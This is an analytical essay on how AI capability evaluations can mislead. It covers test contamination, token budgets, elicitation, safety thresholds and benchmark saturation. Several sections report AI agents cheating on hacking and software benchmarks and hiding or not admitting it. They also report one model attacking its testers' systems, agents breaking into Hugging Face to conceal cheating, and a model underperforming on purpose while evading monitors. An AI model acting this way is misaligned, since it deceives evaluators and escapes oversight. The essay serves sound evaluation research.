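Angulo and colleagues argue that prior access counts as contamination only if it lets a model succeed without the ability that the score is supposed to show. The CyberGym paper notes that attackers routinely study published fixes because many organisations are slow to install them. Remembering old vulnerabilities is therefore part of the skill if a test measures whether a model could attack a company with out-of-date software, and excluding them would understate the danger. But remembered flaws shouldn't count if the test measures whether a model can find flaws that nobody knows about. *MobileCybench* (2026) follows this rule by not claiming novelty for a flaw that an agent found in 2026 but that had been public since 2023.

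Knowing how a product works is different from knowing its past flaws, and a company that hires someone to test Graylog would want them to know how it works. So Yang and colleagues' 41% may be the better guide to attacks on well-known software, and their 21% to attacks on a company's in-house software, which a model is unlikely to have trained on. But the 41% doesn't reflect only product knowledge, because in about a quarter of the attempts with names restored, the agents brought up past vulnerabilities or guesses about the product's weaknesses.

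The same reasoning applies to medicine. A geneticist who remembers published case reports is good at the job, and a test based on those reports is flawed only if people take the score as evidence of reasoning about new cases. Memorised flags never count as skill because they are useless outside the exercise.

### Private, encrypted and renewed tests

Keeping a test private helps protect against leaked questions, but it makes the test much harder to check. FutureHouse could challenge the answers in Humanity's Last Exam, and Yu and colleagues could find wrong fixes that SWE-bench had counted as correct, because both benchmarks were public. Private questions can still leak, since testers have to send them to the model and the company that runs it may keep them. A private test can also become too easy.

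Encrypting a test limits outside checking much less than keeping it private. The builders publish the test in an encrypted file with the password beside it, so people can read the questions but web crawlers normally can't. OpenAI recommends password protection for this reason. The protection fails once someone posts an unencrypted copy, and it doesn't help with tasks whose source material is already public, as in SWE-bench.

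The challenges in a renewed test, such as a live contest, can be kept secret beforehand, and anyone can examine them once the contest ends. However, Lee and colleagues couldn't repeat their runs often enough during the contests to calculate reliable error bars. Scores from different years also aren't directly comparable, because each contest has different challenges.

No single defence covers every kind of contamination, so readers need to know which defences the testers used. Angulo and colleagues propose a short disclosure form to accompany each score, with "unknown" as an acceptable answer. They had two people check 41 documents, about half from model releases and half evaluation papers. None of the documents addressed all the types of contamination in their scheme. The two checkers often disagreed about when a type applied (their median agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.21), so more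 detailed counts from this audit would be unreliable.

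## Did the model do the task, or find a way round it?

A model that never saw a test in training may still find the answers while taking it. Unlike a model sitting a written exam, an agent can search the web, read files and run programs, and any of these might let it pass without the skill being tested. If the task is to break into a server, the agent might find a write-up of the challenge online and copy the flag. If the task is to repair a program, it might download a later version that already contains the fix.

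Hamin and Edelman, of NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), sort these shortcuts into two groups in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. In "solution contamination", the agent obtains information that reveals the answer. In "grader gaming", it satisfies the automatic marking without doing the task, for example by overloading a server when it was supposed to exploit a particular flaw.

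### What counts as cheating?

Testers define cheating differently. AISI counts an action as cheating if it is outside the task's scope or breaks a stated rule, and makes no claim about intent. Hamin and Edelman's broader definition covers any case in which a model exploits a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the testers built it, even if no rule forbids it.

The broader definition is more relevant to validity, because an agent can follow every rule and still get a misleading score. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* examines 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks and finds that many shortcuts were ordinary actions, such as searching the web or saving a result for reuse. On Frontier Science, a set of research questions from OpenAI, 67% of 494 passing runs had misleading scores, mostly because the agent had found the paper behind the question and copied its solution. One benchmark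 gave full marks to an empty submission.

### How often do models try?

AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, published in July 2026, used a language model to review the reasoning and actions of five models on hacking tasks. All five attempted to cheat. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports rates from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% (67 of 475) for GPT-5.4. The other percentages also fit 475 runs per model. With that many runs, the gap between the highest and lowest rates is probably not due to chance, but GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6 Sol (12.6%) and GPT-5.5 (11.4%) are too close to rank.

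AISI treats these rates as lower bounds because its monitor may have missed some attempts. It also revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, which would inflate the rates.

The rates count attempts to cheat, so they don't show how much cheating inflated AISI's scores. AISI's staff read transcripts before they publish a capability result, and as far as they know, no published result has included a successful cheat. The most persistent attempt came on a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible. The model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's test systems, which set off a security alert. AISI thinks the attempt could have worked against weaker systems.

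AISI also asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited. They didn't reliably admit it, and they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning wasn't much better evidence. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of cheating cases, and that GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning contained no sign of the prohibited action in 40%. Testers therefore need to check a model's actions as well as what it writes about them.

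### What happens when testers forbid it?

AISI's tasks came with rules. In *Every Model Cheats* (2026), Kouremetis, Dawson and colleagues at the security company Dreadnode tested what difference rules make. They ran 22 models on 23 medium-difficulty Cybench challenges with three sets of instructions. The first didn't mention cheating. The second told the agent not to search for the solution or read the flag from the test's own files. The third listed the prohibited shortcuts and warned that using any of them meant automatic failure. The agents had web search tools in all three.

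That made 1,518 runs. A judge model read each one, and a simple program then searched for signs the judge had missed. The judge reconsidered any disagreements, and a person settled the ones that remained. The researchers excluded one model's runs under the second set of instructions because that model usually quit without doing anything.

| | No ban | Short ban | Ban with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
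| Runs with a cheating attempt | 33.0% | 18.6% | 8.5% |
| Runs that passed | 41.5% | 42.2% | 36.6% |
| Runs that passed without cheating | 26.1% | 36.0% | 34.4% |
| Share of passes that involved cheating | 37.1% | 14.7% | 5.9% |

Without a ban, 78 of the 210 passes involved cheating, and removing them cuts the average pass rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. Kouremetis and colleagues attribute the whole 15-point gap to cheating, but their own results suggest the true inflation was smaller. They counted a run as cheating if the agent searched for the challenge or the contest by name, even if it found nothing useful. Some of those agents would presumably have solved the challenge anyway.

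The short ban supports this reading. The 21 models with usable results passed 205 times without the ban and 204 times with it, while their clean passes rose from 130 to 174. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 19 times without the ban, but only 8 of those passes were clean. With the ban, all 20 of its passes were clean, so the earlier count of 8 greatly understated what it could do. If the clean pass rates under the two bans, 34% to 36%, are about what the models can achieve honestly, cheating had inflated the original average by 5 to 7 points. That assumes the audit caught most of the cheating that continued under the bans.

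"Cheating" is also a debatable word for the first set of runs. Nobody had told the agents not to search, and 161 of the 167 affected runs involved search tools the agents had been given. Many of these runs might not count as cheating under AISI's definition, but they are still a problem for anyone who wants to know whether a model can solve the challenges itself.

Clear rules take almost no effort to add and evidently help, but they don't stop all cheating. Under the strictest instructions, eight models still produced 11 passes by cheating. In seven runs, a model referred to the ban and then broke it. The number of runs in which the agent searched the web for solutions fell from 161 to 25, but the number in which it probed the test environment rose from 15 to 20. Results for individual models are uncertain because each model attempted each task only once per set of instructions. The researchers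 estimate that a model's total could change by four tasks through chance alone.

### Why did earlier audits find so little?

CAISI's audit, published in late 2025, found successful cheating in 0.3% of its Cybench logs. Kouremetis and colleagues also cite an April 2026 audit by Stein, Brown and colleagues, who found it in 16 of 464 successful runs, or 3.4%. These two percentages and the 37.1% measure different things, so the differences between them don't show a sharp rise in cheating.

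CAISI counted only successful cheating that a person confirmed, and divided by all its logs, including the failures. Dividing Dreadnode's 78 passes by all 506 runs without a ban gives 15.4%. That is still about fifty times CAISI's figure, so the denominator explains only a small part of the difference.

The models and their tools probably explain more of the difference between the two results. CAISI reviewed old logs, mostly from models that are weak by current standards, and found four successes, three by GPT-5 and one by o3. Those agents could reach the internet only through general programming tools, while Dreadnode's had tools made for searching the web. Dreadnode also counted suspicious searches that didn't lead to the answer, which CAISI would have ignored.

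Kouremetis and colleagues suggest that bans in earlier tests may have suppressed cheating. This can't explain CAISI's low figure, because CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* acknowledges that the agency's instructions hadn't forbidden looking up Cybench flags or walkthroughs. To find out how much each difference matters, someone would have to run the same models with both sets of tools and apply both definitions to the logs.

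Audit results can depend heavily on whether auditors count attempts or successes. In CAISI's own logs, every model it checked for guessing had tried to guess a flag on at least one Cybench task, but none had ever guessed right.

### One model, three time horizons

For one recent model, the treatment of cheating made more difference than anything else in the result. In June 2026, METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol on its software tasks and detected more cheating than for any public model it had tested in the same harness. It calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

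| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Drop | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement, and considers anything above 16 hours unreliable with this set of tasks. The figures differ so much because the set has few very long tasks, and these largely determine where the fitted curve crosses 50%. Dropping the affected runs left no data for several of these long tasks.

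METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was probably not far ahead of other leading models, but it had to rely on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure would put the model roughly level with the older Claude Opus 4.6.

AISI found a different ranking, in which GPT-5.6 Sol cheated slightly less often than GPT-5.4. METR says the harness's instructions and the exact wording of tasks can affect how much a model cheats. A cheating rate, like a score, therefore applies to a model in a particular set-up.

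### Which scoring rule is best?

All three rules try to fill in a missing fact, which is how the affected runs would have gone without the shortcut. Let *c* be the share of runs affected by cheating, *s* the success rate on the other runs, and *q* the rate at which the affected runs would have succeeded honestly. The score that testers want is

*S* = (1 − *c*)*s* + *cq*

Counting affected runs as failures sets *q* to zero. Dropping them sets *q* equal to *s*. Counting the passes among them as successes sets *q* to the share that passed.

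In Dreadnode's runs without a ban, *c* was 33.0% and *s* was 38.9%, so the three rules give the following scores:

- **Failures:** 26.1%
- **Dropped:** 38.9%
- **Successes:** 41.5%

The runs with bans provide a rough check. If the models' honest score is 34% to 36%, then *q* was about 25% to 30%. Counting cheating as failure would then have understated their score by 8 to 10 points, and dropping the runs with cheating would have overstated it by 3 to 5 points.

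Dropping the affected runs came closest here, but it has a built-in bias. An agent has more reason to look for a shortcut when it is stuck, so the affected runs are likely to be on tasks it finds hard, and leaving them out makes the test easier. In the extreme case, GPT-5.6 Sol, METR would have had to drop the runs it most needed.

CAISI suggests that testers discard affected runs when cheating is rare, and have a judge model mark them as failures when it is common. Discarding them is safe when cheating is rare, because if it affects 1% of runs, the choice of rule can't change the score by more than about a point. Marking common cheating as failure is fair to models that follow the rules, as long as the testers have stated them. But the score then measures obedience as well as skill, and a model that breaks the rules looks less capable than it is. Underestimating a model is the worse error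 in a test of dangerous abilities, so METR's 11.3 hours is better read as a low estimate.

The best remedy is to remove the shortcut and run the affected tasks again, which replaces the guess about *q* with a measurement. If there is no time before a model's release, testers can report the results under all three rules, as METR did. If the three figures are close, the cheating has little effect on the result.

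### Reading the logs

These corrections require knowing which runs to correct, and a table of results doesn't show whether an agent solved a task or copied the answer. In *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026), Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues therefore argue that testers should systematically examine what an agent was given, what it did and what it submitted. They say that better test design would help, but that no designer can foresee every shortcut a capable agent will find.

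Logs can also show that a score is too low. Kirgis and colleagues examined τ-Bench Airline, a customer-service test with 50 tasks, and found errors or ambiguities in 25 of them. Across 13 agents, the average share of tasks that an agent would pass five times out of five was 20.8% on the full test and 40.0% on the 25 sound tasks. The agents consistently passed almost none of the flawed tasks, and anyone looking only at the total score would have blamed the agents for those failures.

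Most companies don't publish this kind of check for hacking tests. Kouremetis and colleagues read the reports of the seven companies whose models they tested. Four of the companies evaluate hacking, and none of those four reported auditing the results for cheating. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic excluded runs with cheating from the software-engineering scores but did not describe the same check for the hacking scores.

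The amount of work involved is one likely reason. Dreadnode's runs contained about 168,000 messages, an average of 111 per run. METR tests a model with about 1,000 runs and uses language models, keyword searches and manual checks to flag suspicious ones. Several people then review the flagged runs. The whole evaluation usually takes at least one to two weeks, although the runs could in theory finish in a day.

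Language models reduce the work of reading transcripts, but they miss some cheating. Dreadnode's judge tended to overlook cheating in runs of more than 100 messages, and the average run was longer than that. The automated judge in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* caught 29 of 38 runs in which people had found copying, and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 honest ones. CAISI found that its reviewers became more reliable when it gave them the intended solution and examples of what did and didn't count as cheating.

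Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge the objection that using a model to read another model's logs brings back the problems of automatic marking. They reply that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the task, and that reading a few logs closely is often more useful than paying for extra runs. Given their error rates, these judges seem suited to choosing which runs people should read, but not to giving the final verdict.

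### Isn't resourcefulness a skill?

Kirgis and colleagues argue that a test exists to predict what an agent will do elsewhere, and that a success that depends on a quirk of the test may not carry over. They are responding to the objection that a model that finds an unexpected way in has still shown something useful, because a real attacker doesn't care whether a method is elegant.

Some shortcuts would also work outside the test and others would not, as with answers remembered from training. A copied flag is useless outside the exercise, but real attackers look up published flaws, so banning every search could lead evaluators to underestimate the model. As a compromise, CAISI runs its coding tests offline but allows agents in its hacking tests to install software and visit approved websites.

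An attack on the test environment is evidence of hacking ability even when it doesn't solve the task. The model that tried to get into AISI's systems had been given an impossible task, so it was bound to score zero, and that score would hide the most worrying thing it did. Such attempts can also extend beyond the tester's own systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to conceal that they had cheated on a benchmark, according to iTnews' *Paranoid OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face to hide benchmark cheating*. Testers can exclude such a run from the score and report it separately as evidence of what the model is able and inclined to do.

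## When does a low score show that a model lacks a skill?

One of AISI's hacking tasks was accidentally impossible, so a zero on it isn't evidence that a model can't hack. Most failures are harder to interpret, because testers can't easily tell whether the model lacked the skill or something in the test prevented it from succeeding.

Successes are more informative than failures. If an agent captures a flag without having memorised, guessed or copied it, then it is able to capture that flag, even if it fails on later attempts. A failure shows only that the agent didn't succeed under those conditions. This difference matters most in tests of dangerous skills, where people want to use a low score as evidence that a model is safe.

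### Other reasons for failing

An agent may score low because it ran out of tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Testers limit the tokens, turns or hours an agent can use, and these limits vary enormously. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, converted the limits to a common scale and found that testers typically allow about 16,000 tokens per attempt on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, and up to about 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro.

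The harness can also limit an agent's performance. A long attempt eventually exceeds the amount of text a model can keep in view at once. In McFadyen and colleagues' harness, the model replaces its earlier work with a summary once it has built up 130,000 tokens. Without some such feature, an agent may have to stop with much of its budget unused.

Refusals can also lower a score. AI companies train their models to decline many requests to attack systems, and a refusal normally counts as a failure. Suppose a model refuses 40 of 100 hacking tasks and solves 45 of the other 60. It scores 45%, but it solved 75% of the tasks it attempted. Neither number is a good measure of its skill, because the tasks it refused may be harder or easier than the rest. Filters outside the model can block attempts too. Testers who want to measure skill therefore need a version without these safeguards, while testers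 who want to know what the public could do with the model should leave them on. Results may even vary between users, since OpenAI can make GPT-6 Astra refuse more often for users it has flagged as potentially high risk, according to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

A low score can result from a faulty test. A missing program or a blocked network connection can make a task impossible, and OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's HealthBench scores 19 days after publishing them because it had misconfigured the test. A model could also do badly on purpose. When OpenAI pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, the model managed to underperform undetected.

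### Capability as a curve

In 2026, AISI measured how much the token budget affects benchmark scores. *More compute, more capability* presents the main results, and McFadyen and colleagues give the technical details. The study covers 12 models and seven benchmarks, although most models were tested on only some of them. Two benchmarks test hacking and two test software engineering. The others are FrontierMath (hard mathematics problems), HealthBench and Humanity's Last Exam.

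Each agent made at least five attempts at each task, with a cap of 5 to 100 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. The researchers recorded how many tokens the agent had used when it first succeeded. To calculate the score at a smaller budget, they counted only the successes that came within that budget. A single set of attempts therefore gives a curve of scores for every budget up to the cap. This method may exaggerate the effect of a low cap, because an agent that knew it had a small budget might have used fewer tokens. If the curve is still rising at the cap, the final score is only a lower bound.

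On AISI's hacking tasks, success rose steadily with the token budget. Agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when they had at least 10 million tokens, and some took up to 50 million. If that 8% is a share of the 71 tasks McFadyen and colleagues describe, it is about six tasks.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an earlier study with the security company Irregular, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. It gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. That is about 4.6 doublings, with a gain of 5 to 6 points per doubling.

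The other benchmarks responded very differently when McFadyen and colleagues went beyond the usual budgets:

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Budget in the study | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
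| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

Larger token budgets raised scores only a little on the two software benchmarks, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro, because their usual budgets can already be large. When the starting budget is 1 million tokens instead, AISI reports that raising it to 10 million gives a gain of about 25%.

The gain on Humanity's Last Exam is harder to interpret. A model could submit up to 999 answers to a question and got credit if any was right. The gain was 15.5 points when the researchers told the model whether each answer was correct, and 8.3 points when they didn't. This feedback is realistic for a hacker, who can see when a break-in has worked, but not for someone who needs the answer to a science question.

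### Why a cap cuts off the longest tasks first

AISI also looked at how many tokens a task requires. It took the cheapest successful attempt at each of 78 of its own hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks, and compared the tokens used with the time a skilled person would need. The relationship was roughly

tokens = *k* × (human time)^*b*

where *k* is a constant and *b* is between 0.7 and 1.0. A task that takes a person ten times as long therefore needs between five and ten times as many tokens. A fixed cap leaves agents enough tokens for the short tasks but stops them partway through the long ones. These attempts count as failures, which shortens the estimated time horizon.

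AISI estimates that its 32-step simulated attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and no model completed it with a budget of less than 30 million tokens. That is 1.5 million tokens per hour of human work. At that rate, 2.5 million tokens would cover tasks of up to 1 hour 40 minutes, and 50 million would cover tasks of up to 33 hours.

A rate based on one task is crude, but it fits AISI's other results quite well. For the best models, the 80% time horizon on hacking tasks was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens, which suggests that the token cap was the main limit. With 50 million tokens, the horizon was about 14 hours, well short of 33 hours, so lack of skill probably caused more of the failures. AISI also gives a much steeper rule of thumb, with thousands of tokens for a minute's work and billions for a week's. A 40-hour week is only 2,400 minutes, so this rule is hard to reconcile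 with an exponent of at most 1.

Newer models make better use of large token budgets, so a low cap also understates progress. Among models released over the past year, the trend in time horizons was about 60% steeper at 50 million tokens than at 2.5 million. AISI's February estimate that horizons were doubling every 4.7 months used the lower cap. If that trend were also 60% steeper at the higher cap, the doubling time would be about 2.9 months. However, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks.

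### When the curve is flat

HealthBench is the exception in AISI's study. A token budget more than 600 times the usual one raised scores by only 0.3 points, and all six models' scores levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. AISI's explanation is that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code or testing an attack. A model that answers a medical question without tools has little to check its answer against.

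The flat curve doesn't prove that the models had reached the limit of their medical skill. Nearly all the HealthBench attempts ended early because the harness stopped the model after it gave several equivalent answers in a row, so most of the extra tokens went unused. McFadyen and colleagues say that the flat curve could reflect real gaps in knowledge, a limitation of the model that marked the answers, or a harness that didn't suit the task.

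Making separate attempts helped. With any answer that scored above the median counted as a pass, the pass rate was 50% for one long attempt and 78% for the best of ten shorter ones. However, most patients couldn't tell which of the ten was best.

To decide whether a curve has flattened, McFadyen and colleagues compare the score at the cap with the score at half the cap:

*g* = (score at cap − score at half the cap) / log₁₀ 2

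One study measures how many percentage points a model's score grows for each tenfold increase in token budget, and treats growth below 1 point as weak. On the hacking tasks, all ten models were above 1 at 50 million tokens, which is good evidence that hacking scores were still rising. The result for any one model could be luck, because with 71 tasks and five attempts at each, two late successes out of 355 attempts are enough to put a model above 1.

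A curve that flattens at a low level is better evidence that a model lacks a skill, especially if other models do well in the same harness. Claude Sonnet 4.5, the oldest of five models that attempted the 32-step attack, levelled off early while newer models got further. The set-up evidently allowed further progress, so the most likely explanation is that Sonnet 4.5 wasn't skilled enough.

### Drawing out a model's best performance

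A larger budget is only one form of elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. Testers can also improve the prompt, add tools, pick the best of several answers or have copies of the model criticise one another. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance by the same amount as using five to twenty times the training compute.

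AISI's protocol is a checklist for doing this consistently. Researchers choose a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results, and run a pilot study. They find and fix glaring failures, check that the model is using its tools properly, and try the prompting techniques that might help. They also report the ideas that didn't work, so colleagues don't repeat them.

Part of the checklist guards against overestimating a model's skill. If researchers refine a prompt on the same tasks that produce the final score, the prompt may work only on those tasks. Under the protocol, they should therefore avoid this kind of leakage. AISI acknowledges that elicitation is partly a craft, and even researchers who follow the checklist can't rule out that someone will find a better prompt.

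### What can an attacker afford?

A test with a very large budget and an expertly built harness may also make a model look more dangerous than it would be in most people's hands. AISI accounts for this in its protocol by considering the resources different attackers have, including technical skill, subject knowledge and computing power. McFadyen and colleagues similarly treat the high end of the curve as evidence about well-resourced attackers and the low end as evidence about everyone else.

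Money doesn't seem to be much of a barrier to isolated hacking tasks. With a limit of 50 million tokens, AISI's attempts cost around $10 on average and always less than $60. At a 30% success rate, each success would cost about $33 on average. In a test of rebuilding existing software from scratch, one model used up to a billion tokens, which would cost roughly $1,200 at $60 per 50 million. That is a lot for a teenager acting alone, but not for a criminal gang. Testers pay much more because they have to run many tasks and repeat each one many times.

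AISI and Irregular suggest using cost per success to choose a budget. This cost is very high at small budgets, when hardly any attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then eventually rises again because the extra tokens go to attempts that have already gone wrong. The budget at which it is lowest is a reasonable guess at what a cost-conscious attacker would spend, but a government determined to get into a particular network might spend far more.

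Expertise may be a bigger obstacle than money, since an attacker has to build a harness, choose a target and get past the model's refusals. But people can share harnesses, and AISI expects large budgets to become more accessible as token prices fall. Publishing the whole curve of scores against budget lets readers look up the score at the budget that worries them.

### Thresholds and inability arguments

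AI companies use test results to judge whether a model has reached a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company's safety framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI's framework has two thresholds for hacking, High and Critical. A model reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many real, critical systems that are well protected, without human help. It also reaches this threshold if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets given only a general goal.

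No benchmark score corresponds to either description, so OpenAI has to infer whether a model fits. If the tests are far from the threshold, a company can make an inability argument, that the model couldn't cause the harm even if someone tried to make it do so. The evidence is typically that the model fails at tasks easier than the harmful act.

This argument relies on low scores, so all the problems above apply to it. The tasks must be ones an attacker couldn't avoid, and the testers' elicitation must be at least as good as any attacker's will be, including with harnesses built after the model's release. A jump from 5% to 30%, as in AISI's example, could take a model past a threshold without any change to the model itself.

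OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High but not Critical. While it was still testing GPT-6 Astra, it announced that preliminary results were strong enough that it could not rule out Critical. It was sensible to act at that point, because waiting for proof of the ability would have meant treating every failure in the meantime as evidence that the model lacked it. By the release in September 2026, OpenAI had concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold.

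OpenAI's case for releasing Astra therefore depends on safeguards. It trained the model to resist jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around its refusals) and added monitoring for harmful actions the model takes without being asked. OpenAI also planned to let only a group of testers use the model for the most advanced hacking work at first. Inside the company, it encrypts the model's files, and its monitoring system alerts staff who can stop a job.

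A successful attack shows that a safeguard can be beaten, but a failed one proves little because another attempt might work. Astra resisted 99.79% of attempts to hijack it with malicious instructions hidden in outside material, up from 96.23%. If each attempt were independent, someone who made 1,000 of them would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once. For jailbreaks, OpenAI addresses this by also reporting how often the model withstands every attack in a series. In the system card, OpenAI says of its alignment tests that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings". Astra can also sometimes evade the monitoring when testers push it to do so.

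### The classified US benchmarks

The US government has been developing its own threshold. In June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that gave federal agencies until 1 August to set up a classified process for benchmarking AI models' hacking abilities. The process would determine the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) would decide which models meet it (Federal Register, 2026). Developers who join the voluntary scheme give the government access to such models before release.

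On 3 August, the White House announced that the voluntary framework had been completed by the deadline, but wouldn't disclose its contents, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). A day later, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) cited briefing attendees who said the framework covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, doesn't clearly define either, and sets a 30-day review period. The companies at the White House meeting agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026).

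By early September, federal agencies faced a lawsuit over the secrecy (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted on 13 October that the framework was still unpublished. The White House's announcement was about the framework as a whole, so it is unclear whether the benchmarks were ready by 1 August. The public doesn't know what the tasks are, how many tokens a model gets or what score makes it "covered".

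There are good reasons to keep hacking tests secret, and this can be done without having the NSA check its own work. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch errors. It proposes that federally funded research centres act as independent assessors, since they already have secure facilities and don't depend on AI companies for money. They could be particularly useful when a model falls below the threshold, because they could check whether it lacked the skill or the test stopped it too soon.

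## What can a test show once models pass nearly all of it?

A near-perfect score doesn't show how much more the model could have done. A benchmark is saturated when the leading models all score so close to its maximum that testers can no longer tell them apart. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* says this tends to happen within one to three years.

Suppose a newer model's odds of passing any given task are twice an older model's. If the older model passes half the tasks, its odds are 1 to 1, so the newer model's are 2 to 1 and it passes 67%. The table shows the same advantage on progressively easier tests of 200 tasks each.

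| Older model | Newer model | Gap | 95% margin of error | Tasks needed to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 16.7 points (33 tasks) | ±9.5 points | About 65 |
| 90% | 94.7% | 4.7 points (9 tasks) | ±5.2 points | About 240 |
| 98% | 99.0% | 1.0 point (2 tasks) | ±2.4 points | About 1,160 |

The newer model is as much better in the last row as in the first, but chance could now easily produce a gap of two tasks. A paired comparison would narrow the margins of error somewhat, but it wouldn't remove marking errors. If only 2% of the answer keys are wrong, that affects four tasks, twice the gap between the models.

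### Why easy tasks carry so little information

Item response theory, which Epoch AI notes was originally developed for educational testing, explains this more generally. It gives the chance that a test-taker passes an item (a question or task) as

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

Here θ is the test-taker's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. When the two are equal, *p*, the chance of success, is 50%. The discrimination, *a*, sets how steeply that chance rises as ability increases relative to difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's time-horizon curve is a special case that uses the logarithm of human working time in place of *b*.

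The information in one result, meaning how much it narrows the estimate of θ, is

*I* = *a*² × *p*(1 − *p*)

A task gives the most information about a model when *p*, the model's chance of passing it, is 50%. With the task's discrimination, *a*, set to 1, a task that a model passes half the time gives 0.25 units of information, and one that it passes 99% of the time gives about 0.01. Testers therefore need about 25 of the easy tasks to learn as much as they would from one well-matched task. If every model passes a task, or every model fails it, testers know the result before they run it.

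The standard error of the ability estimate is one over the square root of the total information. With a hundred tasks, the standard error is 0.2 if the model has a 50% chance of passing each one, and 1.0 if it has a 99% chance. If a model passes everything, there is no best estimate, because a higher ability always fits the results slightly better.

### How common is saturation?

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied 60 text-only benchmarks. They started with 190 that appeared in 61 reports from AI developers and kept only those that at least five reports had used, provided the scoring was clear and recent results were available. They then added widely cited benchmarks and some others to fill gaps. Their measure takes the best score on each benchmark, *s*₁, and the fifth best, *s*₅, and divides the gap by its standard error:

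*R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE

saturation index = e^(−*R*²)

The index is 1 when the five best models tie and falls towards 0 as their scores spread out. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high at 0.7 or above, which means the gap between those scores is less than about 0.6 standard errors. Saturation was high on 29 of the 60 benchmarks, and 14 of those had an index of at least 0.9.

The figure of 29 depends heavily on how the researchers calculated the standard error. To stop a few enormous benchmarks from dominating, they used the square root of the number of questions, so they treated a 10,000-question test as if it had 100. If the best model scored 92% on such a test and the fifth best 90%, the index would be 0.78, or "high". With all 10,000 questions counted, it would be practically zero. The index has five bands, and only 18.3% of the benchmarks stayed in the same band when the researchers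 used the full counts. The ranking of benchmarks changed little (a correlation of 0.92), so it is more trustworthy than the total.

The index also has no term for the maximum score, so five models bunched at 10% can look as saturated as five at 95%. Akhtar and colleagues call the low-scoring case stagnation, and say it is often difficult to distinguish from saturation in practice.

In a regression on all the factors together, a benchmark's age and its number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The raw trend with age was modest and not statistically significant, with 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. The effect of the number of questions is partly built into the saturation index, since more questions mean a smaller standard error. Benchmarks compiled by experts were less prone to saturation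 than others of similar age, but those with open-ended questions were no less prone to it than multiple-choice ones.

Private benchmarks were about as saturated as public ones. If leaked answers were the main cause of saturation, keeping a benchmark private should delay it, so this result is evidence against contamination as the general explanation. Models may have become better at the tasks. Akhtar and colleagues also suggest that developers keep optimising for familiar kinds of question, which they can do without seeing the private questions.

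But only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% confidence interval for the saturation rate of private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%. So the comparison can't rule out a large benefit from secrecy, and it is even weaker evidence about any particular test. HumanEval is one of the saturated benchmarks the paper mentions, and at least one base model can recite nearly all of it.

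### Hacking tests reach the ceiling

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports a leap in scores on many benchmarks, but scores on Cybench had already reached the maximum. According to *Section 3*, an online summary of the card, Anthropic ran 35 of the Cybench challenges. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 89%, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%, and Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview both scored 100%. The newsletter kenhuangus quotes Anthropic's conclusion that Cybench is "no longer sufficiently informative of current frontier model capabilities".

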